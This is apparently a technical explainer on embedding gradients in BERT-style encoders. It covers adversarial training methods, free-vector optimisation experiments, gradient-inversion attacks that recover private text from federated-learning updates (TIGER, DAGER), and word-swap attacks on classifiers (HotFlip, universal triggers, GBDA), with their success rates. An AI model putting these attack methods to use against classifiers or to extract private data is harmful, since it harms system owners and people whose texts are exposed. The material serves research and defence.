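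This bug is hard to overlook because PyTorch raises an error when a program tries to backpropagate from a value with no gradient record. If the program needs a gradient from the scores, `out.logits.requires_grad` should be True. A more ordinary reason for False is that the user copied an example from the documentation. Hugging Face wraps its masked-word prediction example in `torch.no_grad()`, which saves memory by turning the recording off. `model.eval()` switches off dropout but leaves the recording on.

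### What current versions do

The option no longer exists. Hugging Face had already dropped it from the development documentation when 5.1.0 was the latest stable version, and the newer documentation doesn't list it either. A rewrite of ModernBERT's attention code, listed in the version 5.1.0 release notes (*New Model additions*), probably removed it. The version 5.2.0 notes, which have the same title, list a breaking change that stopped ModernBERT from using Flash Attention by default.

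Padding therefore now stays in the batch unless the user chooses the padding-free path by selecting Flash Attention 2 and joining the texts into one long sequence before calling the model. In Hugging Face's example, the output stays joined, so the model no longer has a final copying step where the gradient could disappear.

It is less clear whether the padding-free path accepts vectors. The model's forward method takes `inputs_embeds`, but the documented example builds the joined sequence from token IDs and doesn't show how to use vectors. It should be possible to look up the joined tokens and pass their vectors with the same positions and text boundaries, though anyone who tries this should compare the outputs first. A third-party version, *modeling modernbert*, raises an error with Flash Attention selected unless it receives token IDs, and it does not accept token IDs and vectors together.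 A hook on the embedding table still works there.

These details can change quickly. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records version 5.21.0 on 26 October 2026, then 5.21.1 and 5.22.0 on 29 October. A gradient experiment may be hard to repeat if its report omits the library version.

### Numerical precision

Many people run encoders with 16-bit numbers to save memory and time. In the FP16 format, the smallest positive value is about 0.00000006, and anything less than half of that becomes zero, which is called underflow.

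Suppose a classifier prefers the right label by a margin of 12 in its raw scores, and one entry of a token's vector changes that margin at a rate of 0.001. The loss changes with the margin at a rate of about 0.000006, so its derivative with respect to the entry is about 0.000000006. FP16 rounds this to zero, so a token that affects the margin can appear to have no effect. One remedy is to differentiate the margin instead of the loss, because FP16 can represent 0.001. Another is to multiply the loss by a large number before the backward pass, then divide the resulting gradient by the same number in 32-bit arithmetic. With a factor of 65,536, the stored value becomes about 0.0004.

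The other common 16-bit format, bfloat16, covers nearly the same range as 32-bit numbers, so it rarely underflows, but it keeps only two or three significant digits. During the review of ModernBERT's code, Tom Aarsen compared bfloat16 outputs with and without compiling part of each layer. Compilation is meant only to speed up the calculation, but the differences had a standard deviation of about 0.017 and reached 0.375 at one entry, according to warner-benjamin's page. An analyst who checks a gradient by changing a vector slightly and rerunning the model should use 32-bit numbers, because bfloat16 rounding may be larger than the effect of the change.

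Flash Attention can also add variation to the gradient. Hugging Face notes that ModernBERT's default Flash Attention setting is faster but not deterministic. Leaving dropout on adds much more variation in BERT, which normally trains with a dropout rate of 0.1, but none in ModernBERT at its default settings.

### Special tokens and padding

The classification and separator tokens have vectors and gradients like any other token. An attack program must exclude them from the tokens it can replace, or it may replace one that the tokeniser will put back. It should also exclude special and unused tokens from the list of replacements.

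When the user supplies embedding vectors instead of token IDs, the model has no IDs from which to identify padding, so it needs an explicit mask. With a correct mask, the gradient at padded positions should be zero. A nonzero gradient there means that padding is being processed as text.

Heavy padding has also produced NaN ("not a number"), the value computers return for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. In *Problem with highly padded sequences*, two of the four texts in a batch gave NaN scores, which made the loss NaN too. Another user had the same problem with version 4.48.0 without Flash Attention, but a third could not reproduce it with the latest code.

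ModernBERT's local attention is a plausible explanation. A padded position more than about 64 places after the last real token has only padding inside its 128-token window. If the mask excludes all of that padding, the softmax divides zero by zero. The next global layer can then spread the resulting NaN to the real tokens, because even zero times NaN is NaN. BERT avoids this because every position can attend to the whole text in every layer.

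saran1999, in *Loss = 0 and Gradient = NaN in ModernBERT Fine-Tuning for Regression*, reported NaN gradients with Flash Attention off, whether FP16 was on or off. BERT worked on the same task. The reported loss of exactly zero was probably NaN too, since the library's training program by default leaves NaN losses out of the average it prints. Underflow is an unlikely cause given that turning FP16 off made no difference. Padding is possible, but saran1999 had also trained the model from scratch on private data, so the fault could lie in its weights.

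Bug reports like these can establish that a failure occurred on a particular setup, but not how common it is, because people for whom the code works seldom post about it and many who hit a bug don't either. A short program that reproduces the failure is good evidence of a fault in the code. In the case of the missing gradient, andersonbcdefg had installed the development code from GitHub. ModernBERT first appeared in a numbered release with version 4.48.0, according to that version's notes, *New models*, so the original fault may have affected only people who installed the model early.

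### Memory

The embedding gradient for ModernBERT's longest input, 8,192 tokens, takes only about 25 megabytes in 32-bit numbers. A one-hot matrix for the same text takes 1.65 gigabytes, and its gradient takes the same amount again. Multiplying the embedding gradient by the embedding table gives the same values as the one-hot gradient, and a program can do this for a few positions at a time.

Intermediate results, which PyTorch keeps for the backward pass, take up most of the memory. A plain implementation of attention stores a weight for every pair of positions in each of ModernBERT's 12 heads, or about 3.2 gigabytes for a single layer at full length. Flash Attention avoids storing these weights by recomputing them during the backward pass. Freezing the model's parameters, as in the first code example, saves roughly another 0.6 gigabytes in the smaller ModernBERT, because PyTorch then doesn't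 store a gradient for each of the 149 million parameters.

### Models that return outputs only

Many encoders in daily use run in software with no backward pass. Alibaba-NLP's search encoder *gte-modernbert-base* comes with JavaScript code that offers five number formats, some with only 4 or 8 bits. It also comes with instructions for running it on an embedding server. In the JavaScript example, the query "what is the capital of China?" scores 71.3 for similarity with "Beijing" and 33.7 with "sorting algorithms". A developer can use these scores to rank passages, but the code doesn't provide gradients.

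Low-precision formats can interfere with gradients even inside PyTorch. According to Releasebot, version 5.22.0 of Transformers added backward passes to its matrix multiplications in FP8, an 8-bit format. Rounding the vectors passing through the network as well as the weights also creates a mathematical problem, because the exact derivative is then zero almost everywhere, as it would be for rounded token numbers.

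None of this protects a public model, because anyone can load its original weights in PyTorch and compute gradients there. These gradients will differ somewhat from those of the low-precision copy, so an attacker would need to try the altered text on the copy.

A hosted service with private weights usually accepts only text, so an outsider can't even estimate the gradient by making small changes to an embedding. The outsider can still replace whole tokens and compare the outputs, perhaps using a similar public model's gradients to choose replacements to try.

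## Experiments that move the embedding vectors freely

A model that accepts vectors as input will also accept vectors that belong to no token. An experimenter can therefore compute the gradient, move the input a short way along it, recompute the gradient at the new point and move again. Because each step is short, the errors that make the swap estimate unreliable over long distances matter much less. An experimenter who wants text must then convert the moved vectors back into tokens, which is difficult. The usual method is back-projection, which replaces each moved vector with the nearest one in the embedding table.

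### Training on perturbed vectors

Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to raise its loss, avoids this difficulty because nobody has to read the altered inputs. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, adapted the method from images to text by perturbing word vectors instead of pixels. Their classifier was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time.

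For each training text, they computed the gradient g of the loss with respect to all the word vectors together and built the perturbation

r = ε g / |g|

The perturbation always has length ε. The classifier was then trained to give the right label for both the original and the perturbed vectors.

A model could make adversarial training ineffective by learning word vectors so long that a perturbation of length ε is negligible in comparison. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by rescaling the vectors to a fixed mean and variance. BERT has the same problem in principle because of its layer normalisation.

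On IMDB film reviews, adversarial training cut the error rate from 7.39% to 6.21%, and a variant cut it to 5.91%. The variant finds the perturbation that changes the model's prediction most, regardless of the correct label, so it could also use 50,000 unlabelled reviews. On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short film-review snippets, however, the variant alone raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%.

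On IMDB, random perturbations reduced the error less than adversarial ones did. The error with random perturbations was 7.20% with labelled reviews and 6.78% with unlabelled reviews added. Miyato and colleagues explain that in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient. The typical cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is about 1/√n. An average IMDB review has 239 words with 256 numbers each, or about 61,000 coordinates, so the cosine is about 0.004. To first order, random noise therefore changes the loss about 250 times less than a step of the same length along the gradient.

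Adversarial training also changed the word vectors. In the ordinary model, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", presumably because the two words occur in similar sentences. After the training, it was the 19th-nearest. A small change to the vector can no longer turn one word into the other, which is desirable in a classifier of film reviews.

Miyato and colleagues used the method to make their classifier more accurate, and it did. With images, by contrast, adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. They did not offer the method as a defence, because the perturbed vectors match no words and they assumed that an attacker would have no access to the embedding layer.

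### The same idea in BERT

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, applied adversarial training to BERT and to RoBERTa, a model of the same design with a longer training run. Let X be the token vectors of a text, δ the perturbation, f the model with weights θ, and y the right label. Standard adversarial training then looks for

min over θ of the average over texts of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f(X + δ), y) ]

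The inner part finds the worst perturbation of length at most ε, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss there. No formula gives the worst perturbation exactly, so the program approaches it in steps:

δ ← Π( δ + α g / |g| )

Here g is the gradient at the current X + δ and α is the step size. The projection Π shortens δ to length ε only if δ is longer than ε.

In the earlier two-number example, the gradient at the current token is (0.2, −0.5) and the loss has curvature H = −I. With ε = 0.1, α = 0.08 and a starting point of δ = 0, the first step moves the vector 0.08 along the gradient. The second step would bring the total to 0.16, so the projection shortens it to 0.1. The loss has then risen by 0.049, compared with a first-order estimate of 0.054. The estimate is only about 10% too high over this short distance, whereas it had the wrong sign for the swap to (2, −1).

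Each step needs its own forward and backward pass, so the method takes a lot of computation. But a backward pass that computes the gradient for the input can also produce the gradients for the weights with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages the weight gradients from all the steps and then updates the weights once. It also keeps the same dropout pattern across the steps, so that they all maximize the same loss function. Reusing the pattern raised RoBERTa-large's score on RTE, a small task, from 87.1 to 88.1.

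*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) uses a different inner objective. It searches for the nearby input on which the model's prediction differs most from its prediction on the original, and adds that difference to the training loss. For classifiers, it measures the difference with the symmetrised KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is zero only if they match. The divergence is smallest at the original input, so its gradient there is zero and gives the search no direction. The search therefore starts from a slightly noisy copy.

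Both teams tested the smaller BERT on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. The table shows the gain from each method but not which method is better, because FreeLB's figures come from the official test sets and SMART's from the development sets.

| Task | FreeLB | SMART |
|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one passage imply another?) | 66.4 → 70.1 | 63.5 → 71.2 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 52.1 → 54.5 | 54.7 → 59.1 |
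| MNLI (implication, much larger training set) | 84.6 → 85.7 | 84.5 → 85.6 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 84.8 → 83.5 | 84.1 → 87.7 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 93.5 → 93.6 | 92.9 → 93.0 |

FreeLB raised BERT's overall GLUE score from 78.3 to 79.4, and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8 using an ensemble of seven models per task. SMART's gains are larger on the small tasks, but Jiang and colleagues also changed the optimiser to keep each update close to the previous model, which probably accounts for part of the improvement.

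These methods move the vectors very little. On most GLUE tasks, Zhu and colleagues set the limit on movement, ε, between 0.15 and 0.6 for the whole text. SMART allows each number to change by at most 0.00001, so a token's 768-number vector can move by at most 0.0003. In ModernBERT-large, the distance between "bark" and "neigh" is about 2.5. Distances in BERT and RoBERTa may differ, but a typical word swap would probably move a vector well beyond both limits.

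This weakens the FreeLB paper's claim that its adversary is strictly stronger than one that edits text. Zhu and colleagues base the claim on the adversary's ability to make changes that no text edit can, but a strictly stronger adversary would also be able to make the changes that text edits can. With a limit of 0.6, theirs probably can't make most of those, so a model could resist every perturbation in training and still fail when someone replaces a word. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared embedding noise with real edits for this reason.

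They ran the search from 100 random starting points, with perturbations of up to 1% of the length of X, and all the runs ended at almost the same loss. Within that range, following the gradient seems to find the worst case reliably, both for ordinary RoBERTa models and for those trained with FreeLB.

FreeLB also reduced the largest rise in loss that the search could find. On RTE, the median was 0.00030, compared with 0.00051 after ordinary training. Both numbers are tiny because the test used only texts that every model classified correctly and kept the search within a limit where one reference model made no mistakes. All of these results date from 2019 or earlier, so they don't show how much ModernBERT would gain from the same training.

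### An attempt to turn "bark" into "neigh"

In adversarial training, the projection keeps the vectors close to their tokens. A programmer removed that limit in an informal experiment on ModernBERT-large, posted on a forum in 2025, to test whether following the gradient would move a word's vector to that of the word a person would substitute.

The experiment used two prompts, "The animal that says bark is a ____" and "The animal that says neigh is a ____". ModernBERT's prediction for the first blank was the starting output, and its prediction for the second was the target. The programmer passed the first prompt's vectors to the model, then computed the cross-entropy between its prediction and the target, and the gradient with respect to each vector. If the word "bark" determines the model's answer, one might expect its vector to move toward the vector for "neigh".

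The first results were mixed. The tokens with the longest gradients were reportedly "says", "dog" and "animal". "Dog" isn't in the prompt, so it may be a slip for "bark", or the programmer may have filled in the blank. The lengths are also hard to interpret, because layer normalisation makes the gradient longer when the token's vector is shorter.

The programmer then searched for the vocabulary token whose vector had the highest cosine similarity with the gradient, and found nothing that resembled "neigh". A second search, for the token whose direction from "bark" was closest to the gradient's, gave the same results. The published formula has no minus sign. PyTorch's gradient points toward higher loss, so unless the program reversed it first, both searches used the wrong direction.

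The gradients were also almost perpendicular to the original vectors, with cosines of about −0.01. That agrees with the layer-normalisation identity x·∇L = 0, since the programmer read the gradient at the raw vector, before normalisation. But ModernBERT-large has 1,024 numbers per vector, and two unrelated vectors of that dimension typically have a cosine of about 0.03 or −0.03, so the gradients could also be this close to perpendicular by chance.

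A sample of a few hundred tokens could distinguish the two explanations. By chance, the cosines would vary by about 0.03 around zero, whereas under the identity they would be much closer to zero, apart from a small deviation due to ModernBERT's ε. All the reported values were near −0.01, which slightly favours the identity, but one sentence has too few tokens to settle the question.

Next, the programmer optimised the vectors with Adam, a standard version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each number. The loss soon fell close to zero, and the model's prediction for the blank came to match its prediction for the "neigh" prompt. After 500 steps, the vector for "bark" had moved about 0.8, while "neigh" was about 2.5 away from the starting point. The nearest token to the moved vector was still "bark" by either distance or angle, even after 10,000 steps.

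The direction in which the vector moved was more encouraging. It moved more directly toward "neigh" than toward any other token in the vocabulary, with a cosine of about 0.3. This is far above chance, though the programmer called it "nothing astonishing". If the directions to all 50,368 tokens were random, the highest cosine would be about 0.13. Token vectors aren't random, so the comparison is rough, but the right word is unlikely to have come first by coincidence. The gradient evidently contains some information about which word would produce the target.

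The move wasn't enough to produce "neigh". A move of 0.8 at a cosine of 0.3 covers only 0.24 in the direction of "neigh", about a tenth of the distance. To end up closer to "neigh" than to "bark", the vector would have to move more than 1.25 in that direction, half the distance between the two words, so a move of 0.8 would be too short in any direction. In the direction it took, the vector would have had to travel about 4.2, and the gradient of the loss would have become too small to move it long before then.

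The programmer repeated the optimisation on 64 examples. The loss again approached zero while the total distance moved levelled off, and the movement was spread about evenly over the dimensions. "Bark" was an outlier, so the cosine of 0.3 shouldn't be taken as typical. The programmer attributed this to the example being contrived.

### Random starting points and a second model

In a further test, the programmer replaced the prompt's vectors with random points from an ellipsoid fitted to ModernBERT-large's embedding table. The loss still converged from these meaningless starting points. Again the vectors moved only a short way, and none ended up with a different nearest token.

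The follow-up used Meta's decoder Llama-3.2-1B, with 64 random "sentences" of different lengths. The target was the model's own prediction after "The animal that says 'neigh' is a". The average KL divergence from the target fell below 0.01 in fewer than 1,000 steps. Nearly all the individual numbers in the vectors changed by less than 0.02, and the vectors moved a short way compared with the usual distance between two tokens. This time some vectors ended up nearest to a new token, but the new tokens made no sense.

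The programmer couldn't explain why the two models differed. This may be partly because the starting points weren't tokens. A vector that starts on a token must move at least half the distance to another token before its back-projection changes. A random point may be almost equally far from two tokens, so a tiny move can change which is nearer.

That doesn't explain why the random points in ModernBERT kept their nearest tokens. ModernBERT may have a few tokens near the centre of its embedding table. These would be the nearest tokens to most random points by a wide margin, so small moves wouldn't change which token is nearest. Measuring the gap between the nearest and second-nearest token at each starting point would test this.

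A change of nearest token isn't evidence that the optimisation has found a meaningful word. In Llama, the nearest tokens changed to nonsense, while in ModernBERT, the vector that moved toward the right word kept the same nearest token.

### Free coordinates and constraints

The programmer's explanation is that the problem is overparameterised, meaning it has many more adjustable numbers than are needed to solve it. The conjecture is that gradient descent rarely gets stuck, that the solutions form a very large connected region close to every starting point, and that only a tiny fraction of them correspond to sensible text.

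Comparing the number of free coordinates with the number of constraints gives a partial check. If each word of "The animal that says bark is a" is one token and the special tokens stay fixed, the program can adjust 7 × 1,024 = 7,168 numbers. The target consists of 50,368 probabilities, but the masked-word head computes all of them from one vector of 1,024 numbers. Matching that vector is enough to match every probability, so there are at most 1,024 independent constraints, a seventh of the number of free coordinates.

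At least one exact solution exists, because replacing the vector for "bark" with the one for "neigh" reproduces the target. If the constraints are independent at that solution, it belongs to a continuous family with 7,168 − 1,024 = 6,144 dimensions. The embedding table has only 50,368 points per position, so almost no point in that family corresponds to text.

The count may also explain why the vectors moved so little. If the network were linear and the 1,024 directions that affect the output lay at random among the 7,168, on average only a seventh of the squared length of the move from "bark" to "neigh" would affect the output. The program could leave out the rest, so the shortest sufficient move would have a length of 2.5/√7, or about 0.94, spread over all seven words. The real network isn't linear and Adam doesn't minimize the length of the move, but the observed 0.8 for "bark" is of the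 same order.

Counting can't establish the rest of the conjecture, because a family of solutions can have thousands of dimensions and still lie far from a given starting point or consist of separate pieces. The random starts are good evidence that solutions are close to many points, but they don't show that the solutions are connected. Showing that would require a path from one solution to another along which the loss stays low.

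A better test would reduce the number of free coordinates until the optimisation fails. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, did this with decoders. He optimised the vectors of the first few tokens, just after the embedding layer and with no limit on how far they could move, to make the model continue with a particular string of random tokens. He then lengthened the string until the attack succeeded only half the time.

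The longest string the attack could force grew in proportion to the number of coordinates it could change. In Pythia-1.4b, an open decoder with 2,048 coordinates per vector, changing one token's vector could force about 128 output tokens, or one for every 16 coordinates. Across the Pythia models, forcing each output token took between about 15 and 24 coordinates. When the attack could change only some of the coordinates, or when one perturbation had to work for several texts at once, the string was shorter by about as much as expected from this relationship.

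At that rate, the "bark" prompt's 7,168 coordinates are hundreds of times more than are needed to force one word. The comparison is only rough, because matching a whole distribution is harder than forcing its top token, and Pythia is not an encoder. But it suggests that the ModernBERT optimisation had more than enough freedom to succeed without finding "neigh".

Fort also measured how much weaker this attack becomes when the attacker has to use real tokens. In the smallest Pythia model, an attacker could control about 24 output tokens with one freely chosen vector. With token substitution, controlling a single output token took about 8 input tokens, which makes the free vector about 200 times as powerful. Most of the difference comes from the number of choices. Picking one of 50,304 tokens supplies about 16 bits of information, while a vector of 512 16-bit numbers can hold 8,192 bits. Per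 bit of input, the token attack was 2.6 times as efficient.

Success with free vectors is a poor guide to what an attacker can do by submitting only text. It is a better guide for systems that accept vectors directly. Fort's examples are retrieval systems that insert encoded documents into a model's input and models that place image vectors between the text tokens. Prompt vectors are also optimised freely, but for benign purposes.

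### Recovering private text from weight gradients

If back-projection fails because too many vectors give the same output, it should work better when fewer vectors match the target. Attacks on federated learning are such a case. In federated learning, several parties train a shared model without handing over their data. Each party computes the gradients of the model's weights on its own texts and sends only those gradients to a central server. In an attack, the server tries to work out the texts from the gradients.

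The attacker starts with weight gradients and looks for text that would produce them. To find it, the attacker creates dummy input vectors, measures how far their weight gradients are from the known ones, and adjusts the vectors using the gradient of that error with respect to them.

In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) attacked encoders this way. Their attacker follows the training protocol and knows the model's weights, the number of texts in the batch and the length of each. It sees the gradients of every weight outside the embedding table. Leaving out the table makes the task harder because, with a classification head, only the rows of tokens in the batch have nonzero gradients, which would reveal those tokens.

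The attack relies on the weight matrix that produces the queries, one of the three sets of vectors that an attention layer computes from its input. Let zᵢ be the vector that enters the layer at position i, and rᵢ the gradient of the loss with respect to the query there. The gradient of the query matrix W is

∂L/∂W = the sum of zᵢ rᵢᵀ over all tokens i

Every column of zᵢ rᵢᵀ is a multiple of zᵢ, so every column of the sum is a linear combination of the private vectors. If the batch has fewer tokens than the vectors have dimensions, and the rᵢ are linearly independent, the columns span the same subspace as the private vectors. With 16 tokens and 768 dimensions, the server learns that all 16 vectors lie in a particular 16-dimensional subspace. An unrelated vector would almost certainly lie outside it.

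TIGER runs its dummy vectors through the first 15 layers and measures how far they fall outside the subspace at each one. If P projects a vector onto the subspace, the distance is

D(z, P) = |z − Pz|

The forward loss is the sum of the squares of these distances over all layers and positions, with every vector first scaled to length 1. Without the scaling, the program could bring the loss to zero by shrinking the vectors.

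The forward loss has a weakness when the batch contains several texts, because copies of one correct text also fit the subspace perfectly. TIGER therefore adds a backward loss, which requires the dummy vectors to span the whole subspace. The total is

loss = forward loss + 0.3 × backward loss

On batches of four 32-token texts, removing the backward loss lowered the share of recovered tokens from 72% to 41%. Without that loss, none of the ten attacks produced four different texts, and in three of them all four reconstructions were versions of the same text.

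The program tries 500 random starting points, takes 3,000 steps from each, and keeps the result with the lowest loss. It then maps each vector in that result to the token whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to it. In an encoder it has to optimise all the positions together, while in a decoder it can work from left to right, one token at a time.

This problem is much more tightly constrained than the "bark" one. Sixteen tokens with 768 numbers each give 12,288 free coordinates. Requiring the 16 vectors to lie in a 16-dimensional subspace imposes 16 × (768 − 16) = 12,032 constraints. The first layer alone thus leaves 256 degrees of freedom, because any mixture of the private vectors fits as well as the private vectors do. Later layers remove most of this freedom, since a mixture that fits at the first layer is unlikely to fit after several nonlinear operations. Fifteen layers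 impose about 180,000 constraints, nearly 15 for each free coordinate, although many of them must overlap.

Kalikman and colleagues tested the attack on EmbeddingGemma-300M, a text encoder from Google, using Wikipedia passages and a two-way classification task. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for 16-token texts. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap between the recovered and original tokens, regardless of order, on a scale from 0 to 100. LAMP is an earlier attack. The last column gives the scores after the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to every weight gradient.

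| Texts in the batch | LAMP | TIGER | TIGER with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 90.8 | 48.1 |
| 2 | 15.2 | 87.8 | 27.9 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 80.9 | 20.4 |
| 8 | 18.5 | 71.0 | 21.3 |
| 16 | 23.3 | 60.3 | 22.3 |

Back-projection can return real text, and the information comes from the weight gradients. The result depends little on a good initial guess. On the batches of four longer texts, TIGER scored 72.2 with starting points fitted to Wikipedia text and 68.8 with independent random numbers.

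Scores near 20 probably mean little. LAMP's score rises with batch size even though larger batches make the problem harder, which suggests that much of the score comes from common words matching by chance. TIGER with noise scores about 20 for batches of four or more.

Word order is harder to recover than the words. For a single text of 256 tokens, ROUGE-1 was 64.5, but ROUGE-L was 26.5 because it requires the shared tokens to be in the same order. A server might learn that a medical note mentions a particular drug and a particular illness without being able to reconstruct the sentence.

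Among earlier attacks, TAG (2021) and LAMP (2022) adjusted dummy inputs until the weight gradients they produced matched the real ones. LAMP alternated this with changes to the tokens themselves, using a language model to favour plausible text. DAGER (2024) introduced the subspace test but applied it to real tokens, keeping those whose vectors lay inside the subspace. It works very well on decoders when the gradients are exact.

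In an encoder with rotary positions, such as EmbeddingGemma or ModernBERT, DAGER can find which tokens are present but not their order. For two texts of 16 tokens, that leaves about 10³⁵ possible arrangements. Its yes-or-no test also fails if the gradients are slightly inexact. On a decoder, noise of 0.00001 reduced DAGER's score from 93.7 to zero for a single text, while TIGER still scored 97.4. A continuous search can use a vector that is nearly in the subspace, which a strict threshold would discard.

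TIGER on encoders is much less robust. The same noise nearly halved its score for one text and removed almost all of its advantage over LAMP for batches of eight or sixteen. Adding noise of up to about 0.01 while fine-tuning a Gemma decoder barely affected the decoder's accuracy, so someone training an encoder might be able to block this attack with little loss of accuracy. But gradients differ in size between models, so the same amount of noise could reduce another model's accuracy more. Storing the gradients in bfloat16 offers little protection, lowering the encoder score only from 72.2 to 65.5.

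Batch size sets a firmer limit. Once a batch has as many tokens as each vector has numbers, the private vectors can span the whole space, so the subspace no longer excludes anything. With 768 numbers per vector, 32 texts of 24 tokens are enough. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on batches of 16 to 64 texts, and many of those batches would exceed that limit. Parties that send updates computed from a few short texts are the most exposed.

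## Experiments that swap words to fool text classifiers

An attacker who can submit only text has to replace whole tokens, and the gradient only estimates the effect of each replacement. Studies usually measure these attacks by their success rate, the share of correctly classified texts that the attacker can turn into errors. Published rates on classifiers built from BERT-style encoders range from 16% to 100%. Much of this spread comes from how strictly each study limits the changes, so the rates are hard to interpret without knowing those limits.

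### HotFlip on characters

Before BERT was released, Ebrahimi and colleagues used HotFlip to attack a network that builds each word's vector from its characters and passes these vectors to an LSTM. The network classified articles from AG's News into four classes: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in an article about Soweto changed the network's prediction from "world", with a probability of 57%, to "science and technology", with 95%.

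HotFlip uses the swap estimate to choose each change, and it can also insert or delete a character. An insertion moves every later character in the word one place along, so HotFlip treats it as a chain of N replacements. It divides the estimate by √(2N), the length of the combined change to the one-hot vectors. Otherwise, it could favor long chains merely because they change more characters.

The attacker could alter at most 10% of an article's characters, and each altered word had to end up outside the vocabulary. The second rule excludes changes such as "mood" to "moon", which would give the reader a different word.

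With a beam size of 10, the attack altered 4.18% of the characters on average, or about eight in a 200-character article. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles even when the wrong label had to reach a probability of 0.9. Random character changes did far worse. The attack hardly changed the meaning for human readers, whose median accuracy at sorting the articles fell from 87.49% to 85.71%.

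Ebrahimi and colleagues then retrained the classifier in three ways and attacked it again, this time with character replacements only.

| Training | Error on unaltered articles | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With embedding noise along the gradient | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With HotFlip's own replacements | 7.65% | 69.32% |

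The embedding noise is Miyato and colleagues' method, adapted to characters. It helped, but much less than training on real edits. This result supports the doubt about whether FreeLB's training protects a model against word swaps. The comparison somewhat favours the last row, because that classifier was trained on the same kind of edit that the test attacker made.

Even the classifier trained on HotFlip's changes failed on more than two-thirds of the attacked articles. To save time during training, HotFlip replaced 20% of the characters at once after a single backward pass, without accounting for how the replacements interact. The beam search used in the test recomputed the gradient after every change. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to this difference between the training and test attacks.

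### HotFlip on words

The attack is much harder to carry out fairly at the word level, because replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review will probably change the classifier's answer, as it should. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore added constraints when they attacked a convolutional network trained on film-review sentences. The vectors of the old and new words had to have a cosine similarity above 0.8, and both words had to be the same part of speech. The attack could not change function words such as "the" or replace a word with another form of itself.

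Under these constraints, HotFlip produced only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, or 2% of the test sentences that the network had classified correctly. In one of the odder examples, replacing "good" with "terrific" made the network misclassify a very negative review, even though the review remained just as negative.

The gap between 98% and 2% comes partly from the constraints and partly from the networks. A character-based network computes a vector for any string, and one wrong letter can move that vector a long way. Changing "past" to "pas!t", for example, made "pasturing", "pasture" and "pastor" the nearest words. A word-based network has no vectors for misspellings, so it treats them all as one unknown word.

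BERT falls between the two, because its tokeniser splits a misspelling into several familiar tokens. Most attacks on BERT still replace whole words and, like HotFlip, have difficulty preserving the text's meaning.

### Universal triggers

HotFlip has to run a new search for each text. In 2019, Wallace and others described universal triggers, short strings that each make a classifier err when added to any text. The swap estimate suits the search for triggers because the same token goes into every text, so an attacker can average the gradient at that token's position over a batch of texts and use the average to score every token in the vocabulary.

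Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) point out in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* that triggers are often unnatural combinations of words, which a human reader would easily notice. Triggers are therefore a poor way to hide an attack from readers, though they are good evidence that a classifier depends on particular tokens.

### Optimising a mixture of tokens

Guo and colleagues' attack, GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack), relaxes one-hot token vectors so that a position can hold 0.9 of "door" and 0.1 of "window". For a text of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, the attack keeps an n × V matrix of scores, Θ. A softmax turns each row into probabilities, and the model receives the embedding vectors mixed in those proportions. The loss then has a gradient with respect to Θ, so gradient descent can adjust all positions together.

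Descent might find a mixture that fools the model even though no real text close to it does. GBDA reduces this risk by adding random noise at every step. The weight of token j at position i becomes

π̃ᵢⱼ = exp((Θᵢⱼ + uᵢⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵢᵥ + uᵢᵥ)/T)

Here each u is an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution, and the temperature T is a positive number that the attacker chooses. The formula, known as the Gumbel-softmax, is a smooth approximation to picking the token with the highest noisy score. Picking that token is the same as drawing a token with the softmax probabilities, but the choice jumps from one token to another, so it has no useful derivative.

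If "door" and "window" have noisy scores of 2 and 1 and no other token matters, the mixture is 73% "door" at T = 1 and 99.995% "door" at T = 0.1. The second mixture is practically a real token, so a low temperature keeps the optimisation close to real text, but it also makes the loss less smooth.

The attack minimises the average, over many such draws, of

margin loss + λ₁ × fluency penalty + λ₂ × similarity penalty

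The margin loss is max(s − s′ + κ, 0), where s is the raw score of the right label and s′ is the highest score among the wrong ones. It reaches zero once a wrong label leads by κ, and a larger lead doesn't lower it further. The fluency penalty is the text's negative log-likelihood under a left-to-right language model. That model receives the same mixtures as the target, so it must share the target's vocabulary. Guo and colleagues therefore trained one for BERT. The similarity penalty compares the contextual vectors of the original and altered tokens, and gives rare words more weight.

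The original token at each position starts with a score of 12 or 15, and every other token starts with zero. With BERT's 30,000 tokens, this gives the original a probability of about 84% or 99%. The program draws 10 mixtures at each of 100 steps, or 1,000 per text, which takes about 20 seconds. It then draws real tokens from the final probabilities up to 100 times, stopping when the classifier makes a mistake.

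Guo and colleagues attacked fine-tuned BERT classifiers using 1,000 test texts per task. Similarity in the table is the cosine between the Universal Sentence Encoder's vectors for the original and altered texts. This encoder is a separate network that turns a sentence into one vector.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia (topic) | 99.2% | 7.1% | 0.80 |
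| AG News (topic) | 95.1% | 3.5% | 0.80 |
| Yelp (sentiment) | 97.3% | 4.4% | 0.94 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 93.0% | 1.8% | 0.96 |
| MNLI (implication), changing the conclusion | 84.6% | 5.5% | 0.82 |
| MNLI, changing the premise | 84.6% | 11.3% | 0.86 |

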